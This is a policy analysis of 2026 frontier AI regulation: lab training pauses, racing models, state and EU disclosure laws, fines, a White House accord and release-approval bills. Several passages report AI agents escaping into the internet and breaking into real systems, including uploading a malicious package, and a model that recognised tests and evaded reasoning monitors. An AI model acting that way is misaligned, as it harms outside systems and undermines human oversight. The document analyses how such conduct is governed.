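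On August 18 OpenAI said it had paused reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and error, for two weeks on the latest models it meant to release (Hürriyet Daily News, *OpenAI pauses major AI training run over cyber risks*). Its largest planned run was still on hold, while smaller ones continued. OpenAI cited the breach and tests indicating that its upcoming model, Astra, might have "critical" cyber capabilities. According to Fortune (2026), an internal policy had committed the company to pausing at that level.

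OpenAI probably lost little ground by pausing. At METR's current doubling time, a rival that kept training for two weeks would gain about 9% in task length. OpenAI still tied for first place when it released GPT-6 Astra in early September. Later that month, it paused training again after its agents escaped a second time (Kahn, *OpenAI pauses training a second time after saying its AI agents escaped*, 2026). On October 23 it said it had resumed training its most advanced models with internet access barred (BNN Bloomberg, *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul*, 2026).

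Anthropic, OpenAI's main rival, has shown little sign of following. Days before the August announcement, it insisted that its safety measures were solid enough for it not to slow down, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). The companies' safeguards did become more similar. OpenAI introduced monitoring that automatically pauses a model if staff can't resolve an alert within 30 minutes, and Anthropic said it had built a similar tool, Fortune (2026) reports.

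OpenAI's partial pause is weak evidence on whether one lab's restraint leads others to hold back. OpenAI was responding to its own accident and policy, and rivals had little reason to match a pause that might end in days. They also had to rely on OpenAI's announcements to judge how much the pause had slowed it. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, told reporters in August that it was important to start building tools to coordinate pacing "across labs and across countries."

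### What a regulator could supply

If the companies are in the middle region, a regulator may not need to order anyone to slow down. It could place evaluators inside each company and promptly tell the others if one speeds up, so that companies would gain less from racing in secret. It could also set a date for a joint pause, so that no company had to go first, and confirm that every company had kept to it. The date matters because, given the result on faster detection, a regulator that only reported who had already stopped might encourage every company to wait for the others.

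If the companies think the hazard is below the lower cutoff, confidence that their rivals will hold back can't get them to slow down. Convincing evidence of danger might raise their estimate above that cutoff, and public money for safety research could reduce the cutoff. Otherwise a regulator would have to change what the companies earn from racing or impose a common rule. Evidence that AI was safer than the companies had thought would lower their estimate and could end a voluntary slowdown.

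A regulator would find it hard to tell which case applied. Fudenberg and Koh assume that firms know the hazard and, in *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, that they also know exactly what level of capability safety knowledge can handle. Real companies disagree about both. If one thinks the hazard is 0.9 and its rival thinks 0.3, the rival will race even if it has perfect information about everything else.

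Safety knowledge in that model also advances at the same speed whether the firms race or pause. If researchers need the newest AI systems to study their dangers, a pause would slow safety work too, so it would be worth less. On the other hand, Fudenberg and Koh's firms care only about their own profits. Companies that also cared about the harm a disaster would do to others would find it easier to hold back.

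*Racing to Ruin* also makes the simplifying assumption that the danger ends when development does. Fudenberg and Koh consider the alternative case, where existing models stay dangerous. Stopping would then spare a firm only the additional hazard of going further, so a severe but constant hazard could not end the race. A higher background risk would even prolong it, because firms that already expect a disaster have less future profit to protect.

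## Disclosure laws and audits, and what they reveal

To reassure close rivals about each other, a regulator would first have to know what each company was doing. The laws that apply to frontier developers provide this information mainly by requiring companies to describe their own safety practices. California and the European Union can already enforce such laws, and New York and Illinois can enforce theirs from January 1, 2027. None of the four laws limits how fast a company develops AI.

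### California, New York and Illinois

California's SB 53 took effect on January 1, 2026. It covers any company that trains a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, including later fine-tuning. The heaviest duties apply only to large developers, meaning those with more than $500 million in revenue the year before. The text of the law, in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), requires a large developer to produce four kinds of document:

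- A public safety framework that describes how the company identifies and reduces catastrophic risks. The company has to review it every year and publish any important change, with a reason, within 30 days.
- A public report on each new model, no later than the day of release, with a summary of the company's risk assessments and of any part outside evaluators played.
- A confidential summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use. This goes to the state's Office of Emergency Services every three months, or on another reasonable schedule that the company chooses.
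- A confidential report on any "critical safety incident" within 15 days of discovering it, or within 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury.

A catastrophic risk is one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or do more than $1 billion of damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve a model that helps with a weapon of mass destruction, carries out a serious crime or cyberattack without supervision, or evades control.

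SB 53 doesn't let any official order a company to stop training. Only the framework could slow a company down, because a company that fails to follow its own framework breaks the law. If the framework commits the company to pausing at some level of danger, it has to pause. But the company can drop that commitment and publish its reasons up to 30 days later, and it faces less legal risk if it never makes the commitment.

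The first public accusation under SB 53 came in February 2026, when the Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleged that OpenAI had violated the law's requirements on safety frameworks when it released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model. The group's founder, Tyler Johnston, told Fortune that the alleged violation was especially embarrassing because the law requires so little. A company can adopt any safety framework it likes and change it as needed, as long as it follows the framework and is honest about it.

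The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* uses nearly the same definitions and filings, but gives companies 72 hours to report an incident instead of 15 days. It also forbids a large developer to "develop, deploy, or operate" a frontier model in the state without a current disclosure statement. The statement contains only the company's name, addresses, main owners and contacts, so this requirement doesn't limit how fast a company can develop AI once it has filed.

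Governor JB Pritzker signed Illinois's SB 315 in early July 2026. It has a similar registration rule and a 72-hour deadline for incident reports. Unlike the other two states' laws, it will also require each large developer to hire an independent auditor every year from January 1, 2028, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026). The duty to publish a framework starts on the same date. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) argues that the three laws together amount to a national standard, since developers release their models in every state.

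The Illinois auditor checks whether the company has substantially complied with the law, which includes following its own framework. The required audit does not cover whether the framework is good enough or whether the model is safe. The auditor can read unredacted versions of what the company has published, but the company may forbid copying or note-taking. State officials receive a redacted copy of the audit report.

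Lawmakers in New York and California considered requiring outside evaluation but dropped the requirement. According to *Toward a Federal Framework*, a paper from the Washington think tank CSIS, New York's bill originally made outside evaluation mandatory, but lawmakers removed the provision after fierce opposition. California's legislators added a similar clause to SB 53 in July 2025 and later removed it. An earlier California bill, SB 1047, would have required developers to be able to shut a model down completely. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in 2024, and none of the newer bills CSIS examined from California, Illinois, Michigan and New York revived the shutdown requirement.

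### The European Union

The EU AI Act extends to smaller models. It presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations poses "systemic risk", and the EU's AI Office can designate models below that threshold. The companies that provide these models must also evaluate them, assess and reduce their risks, report serious incidents, and protect them against theft and tampering.

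The Act leaves the details of how to carry out these duties to a voluntary Code of Practice, which companies can follow to show that they comply. CSIS notes that the Code calls for outside evaluators, with exceptions if a model is similar to one already judged safe or if the company can't find qualified experts. The Code's deadlines for reporting incidents range from two days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure to 15 days for less severe harms, with five days for a serious cybersecurity breach.

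The Act's duties began on August 2, 2025, but the European Commission could not enforce them for another year. Since August 2, 2026, it has been able to demand documents, test models itself, require a company to reduce a risk and impose fines. Models on the market before the duties began have until August 2027 to comply. The Commission also has power over release, because it can restrict a model or withdraw it from the EU market. A company could then keep the model for its own research, because the Act mostly does not regulate purely internal use.

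| | California | New York | Illinois | European Union |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Enforceable from | January 2026 | January 2027 | January 2027; framework and audits 2028 | August 2026 |
| Training compute (operations) | Over 10²⁶ | Over 10²⁶ | Over 10²⁶ | Over 10²⁵, or by designation |
| Usual deadline for reporting incidents | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours | 2 to 15 days under the Code |
| Yearly outside audit | No | No | Yes | No |
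| Largest fine | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million | $1 million, then $3 million | 3% of worldwide revenue, or €15 million if higher |

### What the fines amount to

The state fines are tiny compared with what the leading companies earn. Benjamin Todd, in *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (2026), put the combined annualized revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic at $100 billion by July. A company with half of that earns:

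$50 billion ÷ 8,760 hours = about $5.7 million an hour

The largest fine in California equals about 11 minutes of this revenue, and the largest in New York or Illinois about 32 minutes. New York's original law allowed $30 million for a repeat violation, or a little over five hours of revenue, before an amendment cut it to $3 million, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*. A prosecutor who found several violations could add the fines together. The EU's limit of 3% would be $1.5 billion, or 11 days of revenue, but it is based on the previous year's revenue, so it would be lower for a company growing this fast.

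Small fines may be enough to make companies file documents, because filing costs them little. They are much less likely to make a company keep a promise that would delay it. In Gan's example with three racing companies, a month's delay costs a company 2.75% of its expected value. OpenAI was reportedly seeking funding in September at a valuation of about $1.4 trillion, according to Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*. At that valuation, the delay would cost:

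2.75% × $1.4 trillion = $38.5 billion

This is nearly 13,000 times the largest state fine. Even a $1.5 billion EU fine would cost only about as much as a delay of a little over a day. Gan's percentage depends on an assumed value for being first, but even if the percentage were a hundred times too high, the state fine would still be far too small to matter.

The penalty for failing to register is even lower. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, in a version from before the governor signed the bill, sets it at $1,000 a day. A full year of penalties would total $365,000, or about four minutes of revenue.

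### The White House Accord

The federal government has no comparable law. On September 29, 2026, President Trump and the heads of several companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the term Trump prefers to "artificial intelligence". The signatories were OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, SpaceXAI and the chipmaker Nvidia. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes four layers of controls that a company training frontier models should have:

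1. Internal controls that monitor a model's capabilities and behavior during training and deployment, and keep it from hacking into other systems.
2. An internal team that checks whether these controls work and whether the company fixes the problems they reveal.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator that assesses the controls.
4. An independent committee of the board that receives reports from all of these groups and makes sure the company acts on them.

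The accord goes further than the state laws in one respect, because its controls begin during training and the outside auditor is supposed to judge whether they work. An Illinois auditor only has to check compliance. But the accord has no penalties and creates no legal requirements. Trump called it "morally binding" and said the companies should police themselves. The accord also doesn't address speed, so a company could satisfy all four layers and still develop AI as fast as its computing power allowed.

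Companies that keep to the accord may struggle to find good outside auditors. Latham & Watkins expects a shortage in Illinois because financial auditors often lack AI safety expertise, while safety researchers may lack auditing experience or enough independence. Auditors who work under the accord could gain experience before the Illinois requirement begins in 2028.

The signatories disagreed about how much the accord had settled. Amodei called it "a start", according to Basu, while David Sacks, Trump's AI adviser, presented it as the companies accepting responsibility for safety. The accord leaves open whether its measures will later become law. Even without such a law, a company that falsely claimed in public to follow the accord might be sued for deceiving its customers.

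### How the 2026 break-ins became known

The accord's clause about hacking followed a series of incidents in which AI models broke into real systems during tests. In July, OpenAI's escaped agents targeted Hugging Face, which hosts AI models, among others. Anthropic disclosed four break-ins by Claude models between July 30 and September 9. Meta reported one in August, and Google later confirmed that Gemini had also entered other companies' systems.

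Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) explains that the company's staff had told the models they were in a simulation, but a configuration error had connected them to the internet. One model, Claude Mythos 5, uploaded a malicious package to a public software repository. Anthropic concluded that the models had discounted evidence that their surroundings were real and had pursued their tasks recklessly, but it found no sign that they had tried to hide what they did.

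*California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026) reports that SB 53 did not cover OpenAI's hack, although the law had been in force for half a year. Most categories in its definition of a critical safety incident require a death, an injury or harm on a catastrophic scale. The remaining one covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls, but only if this shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote the law, called the omission a mistake. New York and Illinois copied the definition, so their laws would not have covered the hack either, despite their shorter deadlines. The EU's Code might have covered it, since it sets a five-day deadline for serious cybersecurity breaches.

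The public learned about the break-ins mostly from the companies themselves. This is a weak basis for oversight, because a company that looks hard for incidents and reports them appears more dangerous than one that doesn't look. Journalists uncovered some of the rest. According to Basu, the New York Times reported on the day of the accord that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the hacking began.

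California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, then used broader legal powers to investigate the Hugging Face incident. He announced a formal investigation in August and served OpenAI with a subpoena on September 29 (California Department of Justice, *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena*, 2026). The Federal Trade Commission's inquiry into OpenAI and other developers was also reportedly about to escalate (Duball, *OpenAI faces California DOJ subpoena amid growing cybersecurity incident notices*).

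On November 16 Bonta sued OpenAI. LAist's *California is suing OpenAI over its ‘rogue’ AI agent hack* (2026) reports his claim that a lack of safeguards led to the hack. The suit also accuses the company of making deceptive safety claims and being a public nuisance, according to Scripps News' *California AG calls OpenAI a ‘public nuisance’ in new lawsuit* (2026).

A subpoena can force a company to hand over documents it would never publish, but it usually comes after the harm. About four months passed between the hack and the lawsuit, and OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra in that time. At METR's current doubling time, the length of the tasks that the best models can complete more than doubles in four months.

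In August, OpenAI called on California to add stricter requirements to SB 53 (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents*). The request may have been sincere, but OpenAI had just tightened its own safeguards and stood to gain if its rivals had to do the same.

### What outside evaluators can see

Regulators mostly see summaries written by the companies, and the quality of the testing behind them varies. CSIS cites the 2025 AI Safety Index, which found that only three of seven companies reported substantive testing for dangerous capabilities linked to large-scale risks such as biological or cyber terrorism. The index comes from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk. An official who receives a reassuring summary may be unable to tell whether the model is safe or the tests were weak. If there are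 several close rivals, the official can at least compare their reports.

Outside evaluators can learn more, but companies usually decide who gets access and for how long. Google DeepMind, Microsoft, xAI, Anthropic and OpenAI have voluntarily agreed to let the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation test models before public release. METR saw more in its October assessment of Anthropic, but could not publish much of the best evidence.

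None of the three state laws sets a minimum length for testing. A company can publish its transparency report on the day it releases the model, so an evaluator who finds a problem late has no legal way to delay the launch. Illinois forbids financial ties between a company and its auditor and doesn't allow payment to depend on the result. But the company still chooses and pays the auditor and can hire another one the following year, so an auditor that depends on repeat business has a reason to be lenient.

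The reporting schedules are also slow compared with the pace of development. If task length doubles every 3.6 months, it grows by:

2^(3 ÷ 3.6) = 1.78 times in three months

2^(12 ÷ 3.6) = 10 times in a year

Between one quarterly summary and the next, the length of the tasks a company's best internal model can complete may grow by 78%. Between two annual audits, it may grow about tenfold. Annual audits can check whether a company has good procedures, but they are too infrequent to keep track of what its models can do.

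Quarterly reporting might be fast enough to support a voluntary slowdown in some cases. In Fudenberg and Koh's example, if profits double every six months, two firms can tolerate a three-month monitoring lag when the hazard is about 0.8 or more, but not when it is 0.6 or 0.7. The California summaries don't serve this purpose as written, because they cover risk assessments and need not mention how fast the company is moving. The state also keeps them confidential, so they don't reassure rivals.

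Even a long test with full access can mislead if the model recognizes that it is being tested. OpenAI's system card for GPT-6.2 Astra, which Zvi Mowshowitz quotes in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol: The System Card* (2026), reports more signs that the model knew it was being evaluated. In some tests it was also better at evading monitors that read its reasoning. If a model behaves well because it has noticed the test, the results are little evidence of how it will behave in ordinary use.

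In the Anthropic break-ins, the models made the opposite mistake and treated real systems as part of a test. This mistake makes bad behavior harder to interpret, too. A company can argue that a model attacked only because it thought nothing was at stake, and an evaluator can't verify that without knowing what the model believed. Evaluators can partly address this problem by examining how models behave in actual internal use, which requires access to the company's records as well as to the model.

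### The OpenAI dismissals

Employees often know things that filings and tests don't show, and a dispute at OpenAI has raised doubts about how freely they can share them. On October 9, 2026, the company announced that it had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. It described a "breach of trust" and said an investigation had found that they broke its rules on sensitive information.

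The researchers dispute this and accuse OpenAI of putting its own interests ahead of safety. According to the Associated Press' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026), Korbak said he was told the problem was how he had communicated with METR. He said talking to METR was his job. The three wrote that they feared the company's communications about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement about safety. OpenAI says the firings had nothing to do with safety concerns or speaking out.

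Outsiders can't tell which account is right without knowing what the researchers shared. But the case exposes a gap in SB 53. The law protects employees who work on serious safety risks if they report a substantial danger or a violation to the attorney general, a federal authority, or certain people inside the company. It doesn't cover reports to outside evaluators, so an employee who gives METR the same information would need other protection.

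Where SB 53's protection applies, it is fairly strong. Once an employee shows that a protected report contributed to a dismissal, the company must prove by "clear and convincing evidence" that it would have fired the person anyway. Illinois offers similar protection and also leaves out independent evaluators, while New York's law has no whistleblower provisions. Adding approved evaluators and auditors to the list would be a small change that would make outside testing more useful, because evaluators often depend on staff to learn which questions to ask.

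### Weak rules can make products less safe

A rule can also do harm if it applies to the wrong company. *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari, 2025) models a developer that builds a general-purpose AI system and a specialist that adapts it, for example for hospitals. Each can spend money on making the product safer. Customers pay more for a safer product, and the two companies share the revenue. A regulator can set a minimum safety level for the developer's system, the specialist's finished product, or both.

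The simplest version of their model shows the problem. Suppose each unit of safety brings in revenue of 4, which the two companies split equally, and that adding safety costs a company the square of the amount it adds. If the developer adds d units and the specialist adds e, their profits are:

developer: 2(d + e) − d²

specialist: 2(d + e) − e²

Without regulation, each company adds one unit, because a second unit would cost it more than its half of the revenue. The product has a safety level of 2, and each company earns 3.

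Now suppose a regulator requires the specialist's finished product to reach a safety level of 1.6, below the 2 it already reaches. The developer can now add nothing and leave the specialist to reach 1.6 alone. The developer then earns 2 × 1.6 = 3.2, more than before. The specialist's profit falls to 0.64, which is still better than abandoning the product. The rule therefore lowers safety from 2 to 1.6, and any minimum between 1.5 and 2 would also lower it in this example.

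The regulator can fix this by also setting a minimum for the developer. If the developer's system has to reach 1.2 and the finished product 2.4, each company adds 1.2 units and earns 3.36. The product is safer and both companies make more money. Neither would have added the extra safety on its own, because half of the benefit goes to the other company.

Laufer and colleagues find that the rule backfires in a wide range of cases, as long as the developer would have invested something in safety without the rule and the specialist would have made a profit. The result is a reason not to regulate only the uses of AI. The American state laws avoid this mistake by regulating frontier developers, but they set no minimum level of safety for anyone. The model leaves out competition between developers and assumes that customers can recognize a safer product and will pay for it. But customers may not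 pay much to prevent a catastrophe that would mostly harm other people.

### Regulating companies instead of models

All four laws use training compute to decide which models they cover. In *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025) argue that training compute is a poor test of danger and that regulation should apply to companies rather than models. For example, the rules might cover a company that spends more than a certain amount on AI research or computing power each year.

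They argue in part that capability now depends on much more than the size of a training run. In September 2024 OpenAI released o1, which performed better when it had more time to work on a question. The smaller o1-mini outperformed many frontier models at coding and mathematics but was almost certainly trained with fewer than 10²⁶ operations. A fixed limit can also cover too much, because as computing gets cheaper, more companies will cross it with models that are far from the frontier.

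Training compute is also hard to count. Companies use AI models to generate training data, restart training runs that fail and try techniques that turn out to be useless, and a regulator would have to decide how much of this compute to count. The hardest case is a covered model that discovers a more efficient design, because its successor might be more capable and still fall below the limit. Companies could exploit these uncertainties, and states might resolve them differently.

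The limit may already be hard to apply. CSIS reports that, as of May 2026, Epoch AI estimated that only Grok 3, Grok 4 and GPT-4.5 had exceeded 10²⁶ operations, with no models from Anthropic or Google above that level. Anthropic and Google may well have crossed the limit without publishing enough for Epoch to tell, but a regulator relying on public information could not be sure that the law covered the leading developers.

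A rule that applies to whole companies would work especially well for overseeing internal use. It could cover the security of research secrets, sabotage by employees and the use of AI to automate research, whether or not any single model was large enough to be regulated. SB 53 partly does this, since its main duties depend on a company's revenue as well as on training compute. But a well-funded company that sold nothing and used its models only internally would avoid those duties, though a threshold based on research spending would cover it.

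Spending is an imperfect measure too, because a small company could build something dangerous cheaply, perhaps by copying methods larger companies discovered. Ball and Ramakrishnan accept that rules for particular models and uses still have a place, but they think that, for now, frontier AI regulation should mainly help governments and the public understand the risks. A company's research spending is a reasonable guide to where new risks will appear first, even if it can't show which model will cause them.

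## Government approval before release

No American disclosure law lets an official hold back a model's release. In 2026 the federal government began holding back releases anyway, first by asking companies and then by using export controls. A Senate bill from December would require approval for every advanced model. The bill would in effect formalize what the Trump administration is already doing, according to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026).

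### How the United States came to review releases

The Trump administration spent months dismissing concerns about AI and national security. Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, says this changed in April, when Anthropic announced Claude Mythos, a model with unusually strong hacking abilities. By early May the White House reportedly planned to vet frontier models before release. It had no clear legal authority to require such vetting, a problem that two legal scholars and a former White House adviser discussed on a podcast, Scaling Laws' *Rapid Response* (2026).

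The White House therefore drafted an executive order that made the process voluntary, and invited the heads of the leading companies to a signing on May 21. *AI Governance by Phone Call* (Frazier and Rozenshtein, 2026) reports that a few last-minute phone calls stopped the signing. Trump signed a nearly identical order on June 2, according to *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order* (Lennett, 2026). The main difference was the length of the review. The May draft gave the government up to 90 days with a model, and some in the industry wanted 14, according to *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026) by the lobbying firm BGR. The signed order allows up to 30.

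The text of the order, in the Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), gave agencies until August 1 to set up the following process:

1. Agencies develop a classified test of how well AI models can hack. The director of the National Security Agency decides which models are strong enough to count as "covered frontier models".
2. A developer can ask whether a model it is still working on is covered.
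3. If it is, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to other trusted partners.
4. The developer and the government choose those partners together. They get the model early, partly so that they can protect critical infrastructure.

The 30 days come before the release to trusted partners, so the public may wait longer. The test covers only hacking, so a model that is bad at hacking but could help someone make a biological weapon would not be reviewed. The order also rules out using this process to create any "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement".

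But the order left agencies' existing powers alone, and the Commerce Department soon used one of them. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on Tuesday, June 9, and it was offline by Friday. Schneider (2026), in *Emergency Pod*, reports that the department's export control bureau had sent a private letter restricting foreign access to the model. The bureau apparently acted because of a concern about a jailbreak (a way around the model's safeguards) and a phone call from Andy Jassy, who runs Amazon. With an "is-informed" letter like this one, the department can require one company to get a license for a particular export without publishing a general rule. American users lost the model too, presumably because Anthropic couldn't quickly separate them from foreign ones.

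Canadians still had no access to the strongest models on June 16. Ten days later, the programmer Simon Willison quoted a post in which Dean Ball, a former White House AI adviser, complained about a market limited to "whatever 100 companies the US government will allow access" (Willison, 2026). The restrictions therefore seem to have lasted at least two weeks.

In the autumn the administration made its role more formal. It issued another executive order alongside the September accord, although Vice President JD Vance stressed that it preferred working with AI companies to regulating them (Robles, 2026, *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*). On October 4 Trump announced a Super Intelligence Force, led by Director of National Intelligence Jay Clayton, with Vance and the Treasury secretary among its members (Carter, 2026, *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence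 Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton*). The force has given frontier developers until December 31 to hire outside safety auditors, a year before Illinois will require them. The accord has no penalties, but after the Fable 5 letter companies might be reluctant to refuse.

Outsiders can't easily tell how much these reviews delay other models. A 30-day government review could have taken place during the four months between GPT-6 Astra's training data cutoff and its launch without delaying the launch, or it could have held up a finished model for a month.

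### Three bills in Congress

Three bills would give the government a clearer legal basis for these decisions. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up a system for evaluating advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones. The table is based on the comparison by Hashim and colleagues.

| | MONITOR Act | Revised FRONTIER Act | SAFE AI Act draft |
|---|---|---|---|
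| Sponsors | Sen. Schiff (D) | Rep. Trahan (D) | Reps. Beyer (D), Jacobs (D) and Maloy (R) |
| Who tests | Independent organizations | Independent organizations | Government evaluators inside the companies |
| What triggers government action | Any release of an advanced model | A dangerous model | Internal use or release |
| Power over release | No release without approval | Can block a model | Can block a model, with emergency orders to halt |
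| Stronger state laws | Remain in force | Remain in force | Remain in force |

The MONITOR Act, which Adam Schiff introduced on December 3, would create a licensing system. In September, he had argued in *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands* (Schiff, 2026) that the law should require every AI company to have independent monitors inside it.

Lori Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act is the least prescriptive of the three and sets no binding federal safety standards. The original version, which Republican Jay Obernolte introduced with her and others in July, based duties on the developer's size (Ripon Advance, 2026, *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI*). Obernolte has not formally joined the new version.

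The SAFE AI Act goes furthest. Its sponsors published an outline on November 19 and a discussion draft on December 2. Models would have to meet government safety standards, and evaluators would test them both before the company used them internally and before release. The Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs (2026) describes the bill's emergency power as targeted at models that pose "a serious and immediate danger", and says companies would face civil penalties for violations. The draft would also limit how fast capabilities grow and includes a liability rule.

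The bills differ most in what happens if the regulator is slow. The MONITOR Act keeps a model off the market until the regulator approves it, so a backlog delays every company waiting for approval. If the government instead has a power to block releases, a company can release its model unless the government acts in time, and a backlog can let dangerous models through. The SAFE AI Act has some of both problems because its evaluators must test a model before the company deploys it.

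Most of the SAFE AI Act's measures would take effect only after 18 months, although the Commerce secretary could issue emergency orders almost immediately. At METR's current doubling time, the length of the tasks that the best models can complete would double five times in those 18 months, from 27 hours to about 860 hours, or five months of full-time work. Standards written for today's models could be out of date before they took effect.

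Federal proposals have quickly changed how they treat state law. In July Bullock called a broader draft, the Great American AI Act, the best federal framework yet proposed for frontier AI safety, but judged it worse than nothing because it would override so many state laws. The FRONTIER Act began as the part of that draft on frontier oversight. Stan (2026) reported in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* that senators were still negotiating a bill in September that would both create a power to block unsafe models and override state laws. That month a coalition including Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026), an advocacy group, urged Senate leaders to set a federal minimum and let states go beyond it, as all three December bills would do.

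None of these bills is close to becoming law. Any that haven't passed when the current Congress ends on January 3, 2027, will lapse, and their sponsors will have to start again in a Congress that Democrats control. In September 2025, senators proposed a testing program under the Department of Energy and a ban on selling advanced systems that hadn't met its criteria (Nextgov/FCW, 2025, *Senators propose federal approval framework for advanced AI systems going to market*), but that version of the idea also failed to pass.

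### Anthropic's two proposals

Dario Amodei proposed a similar system in June. His essay *Policy on the AI Exponential* compares frontier models to airplanes, which the Federal Aviation Administration has to certify. Any model above a threshold of training compute would undergo outside testing for four risks: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated AI research that could accelerate the other three. The testers could work for a government agency or for private organizations that the government authorizes and inspects. The government could block or reverse a release, but only over those four risks, and with protections against political favoritism.

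Amodei says Anthropic used to favor disclosure laws because nobody yet knew what form the risks would take, and a detailed law might have missed the important ones. He now thinks the risks are clear enough for binding rules. He says tougher measures may become necessary, perhaps soon, if AI comes to resemble nuclear material more than aircraft.

The comparison with aviation is weaker on pace. An AI model that is waiting for approval can help its developer design the next one, unlike an airplane that is waiting for its certificate.

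In October, Politico published a draft bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. Anthropic said the bill represented proposals it had advocated since June, but the bill gave the government much less power than Amodei's essay had suggested. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026), the government could block a model only if it posed a foreseeable, imminent risk of harm above SB 53's thresholds for a catastrophe. The risk also had to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model evading its developer's controls. This summer's break-ins would probably not have met that test.

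Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, sets out the main criticisms:

- **Courts:** The Commerce Department would have to ask a federal court to block a model. The court would decide without deferring to the department or the evaluators, and would have to weigh the harm from blocking the model. The draft doesn't tell it to weigh the harm from letting the model out.
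- **Evaluators:** They could certify themselves, and the department could never set standards for them. Charlie Bullock expects them to compete by offering the cheapest and least demanding audits.
- **State law:** The draft would override the frontier AI laws in California, New York and Illinois. It would also stop state courts and legislatures from suspending a model because of catastrophic risk.

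Hashim says the draft has good provisions on company security, escaped models and automated AI research. But he says it would arguably make a dangerous release harder to prevent than it is today, and he attributes this to Anthropic's wish to protect itself from an unpredictable administration.

That motive partly justifies the role of the courts. A judge independent of the president is a strong protection against favoritism, and Anthropic had already lost a product because of a private letter. But the motive doesn't justify letting evaluators certify themselves, since weak evaluators protect nobody from political pressure. After the criticism, Anthropic's head of federal affairs said the language on state law was "not precise enough" and would change, and suggested that later proposals would address some of the other problems.

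### What a delayed release costs

The argument that release delays slow development is mainly financial. Ball, in the post that Willison quotes, points out that a frontier model is enormously expensive to train and earns back much of that cost in the few months after release, before competitors catch up and profit margins shrink. Each week of delay shortens that period. A company that earns less on one model has less to spend on the next, so progress could slow.

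Suppose, as a made-up example, that a model costs $6 billion to develop. It earns $400 million a week after running costs while it is at the frontier, and $100 million a week for 16 weeks after that. Rivals will overtake it 16 weeks after it is ready, whether or not the company has released it by then. The table shows what happens if only this company has to wait, using roughly the three review periods that the industry and the White House discussed.

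| Delay | Weeks sold at the frontier | Total earnings | Profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 16 | $8.0 billion | $2.0 billion |
| 2 weeks | 14 | $7.2 billion | $1.2 billion |
| 4 weeks | 12 | $6.4 billion | $0.4 billion |
| 13 weeks | 3 | $2.8 billion | −$3.2 billion |

A four-week delay cuts earnings by a fifth but profit by four fifths, because the company has already spent the $6 billion. On these numbers, the company would make a small profit with the 30 days in the signed order but a large loss with the 90 days in the May draft.

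The result depends on the assumption that rivals don't have to wait. If every company's models go through the same four-week review, the rival models that end the window arrive four weeks later too. The company still sells for 16 weeks at the frontier and only gets its money a month later. At the discount rate of 0.25% a month that Gan uses, this costs:

0.25% × $8 billion = $20 million

The company therefore loses 80 times as much from the same review if the review applies to that company alone. Ball's argument is strong against one-off restrictions like the Fable 5 letter, but much weaker against a review that treats every developer alike. Even under such a review, the company would bear part of the larger loss if foreign developers didn't have to wait.

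Even the larger loss may not slow development much. The companies pay for new models partly with investors' money, and investors care mostly about future profits. The $1.6 billion is about 0.1% of the valuation OpenAI was reportedly seeking in September. The effect would be greater for a smaller company that depended on current sales, or if investors expected the reviews to become longer and less predictable.

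### Development continues during the review

While a company waits for approval, it can keep using the model internally and start training a successor. If it would otherwise have released the model immediately, the review widens the gap between the best model inside the company and the best one outside. At METR's current doubling time, the length of tasks that the company's internal models can complete would grow by about 21% during a one-month review.

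A delay could even speed up research. In Gan's example, a racing company uses 45% of its computing power to serve customers. If a postponed launch left a ninth of that share idle, the company could move those 5 percentage points to capability research, giving that research a tenth more computing power. This wouldn't happen if customers kept the machines busy with the older model.

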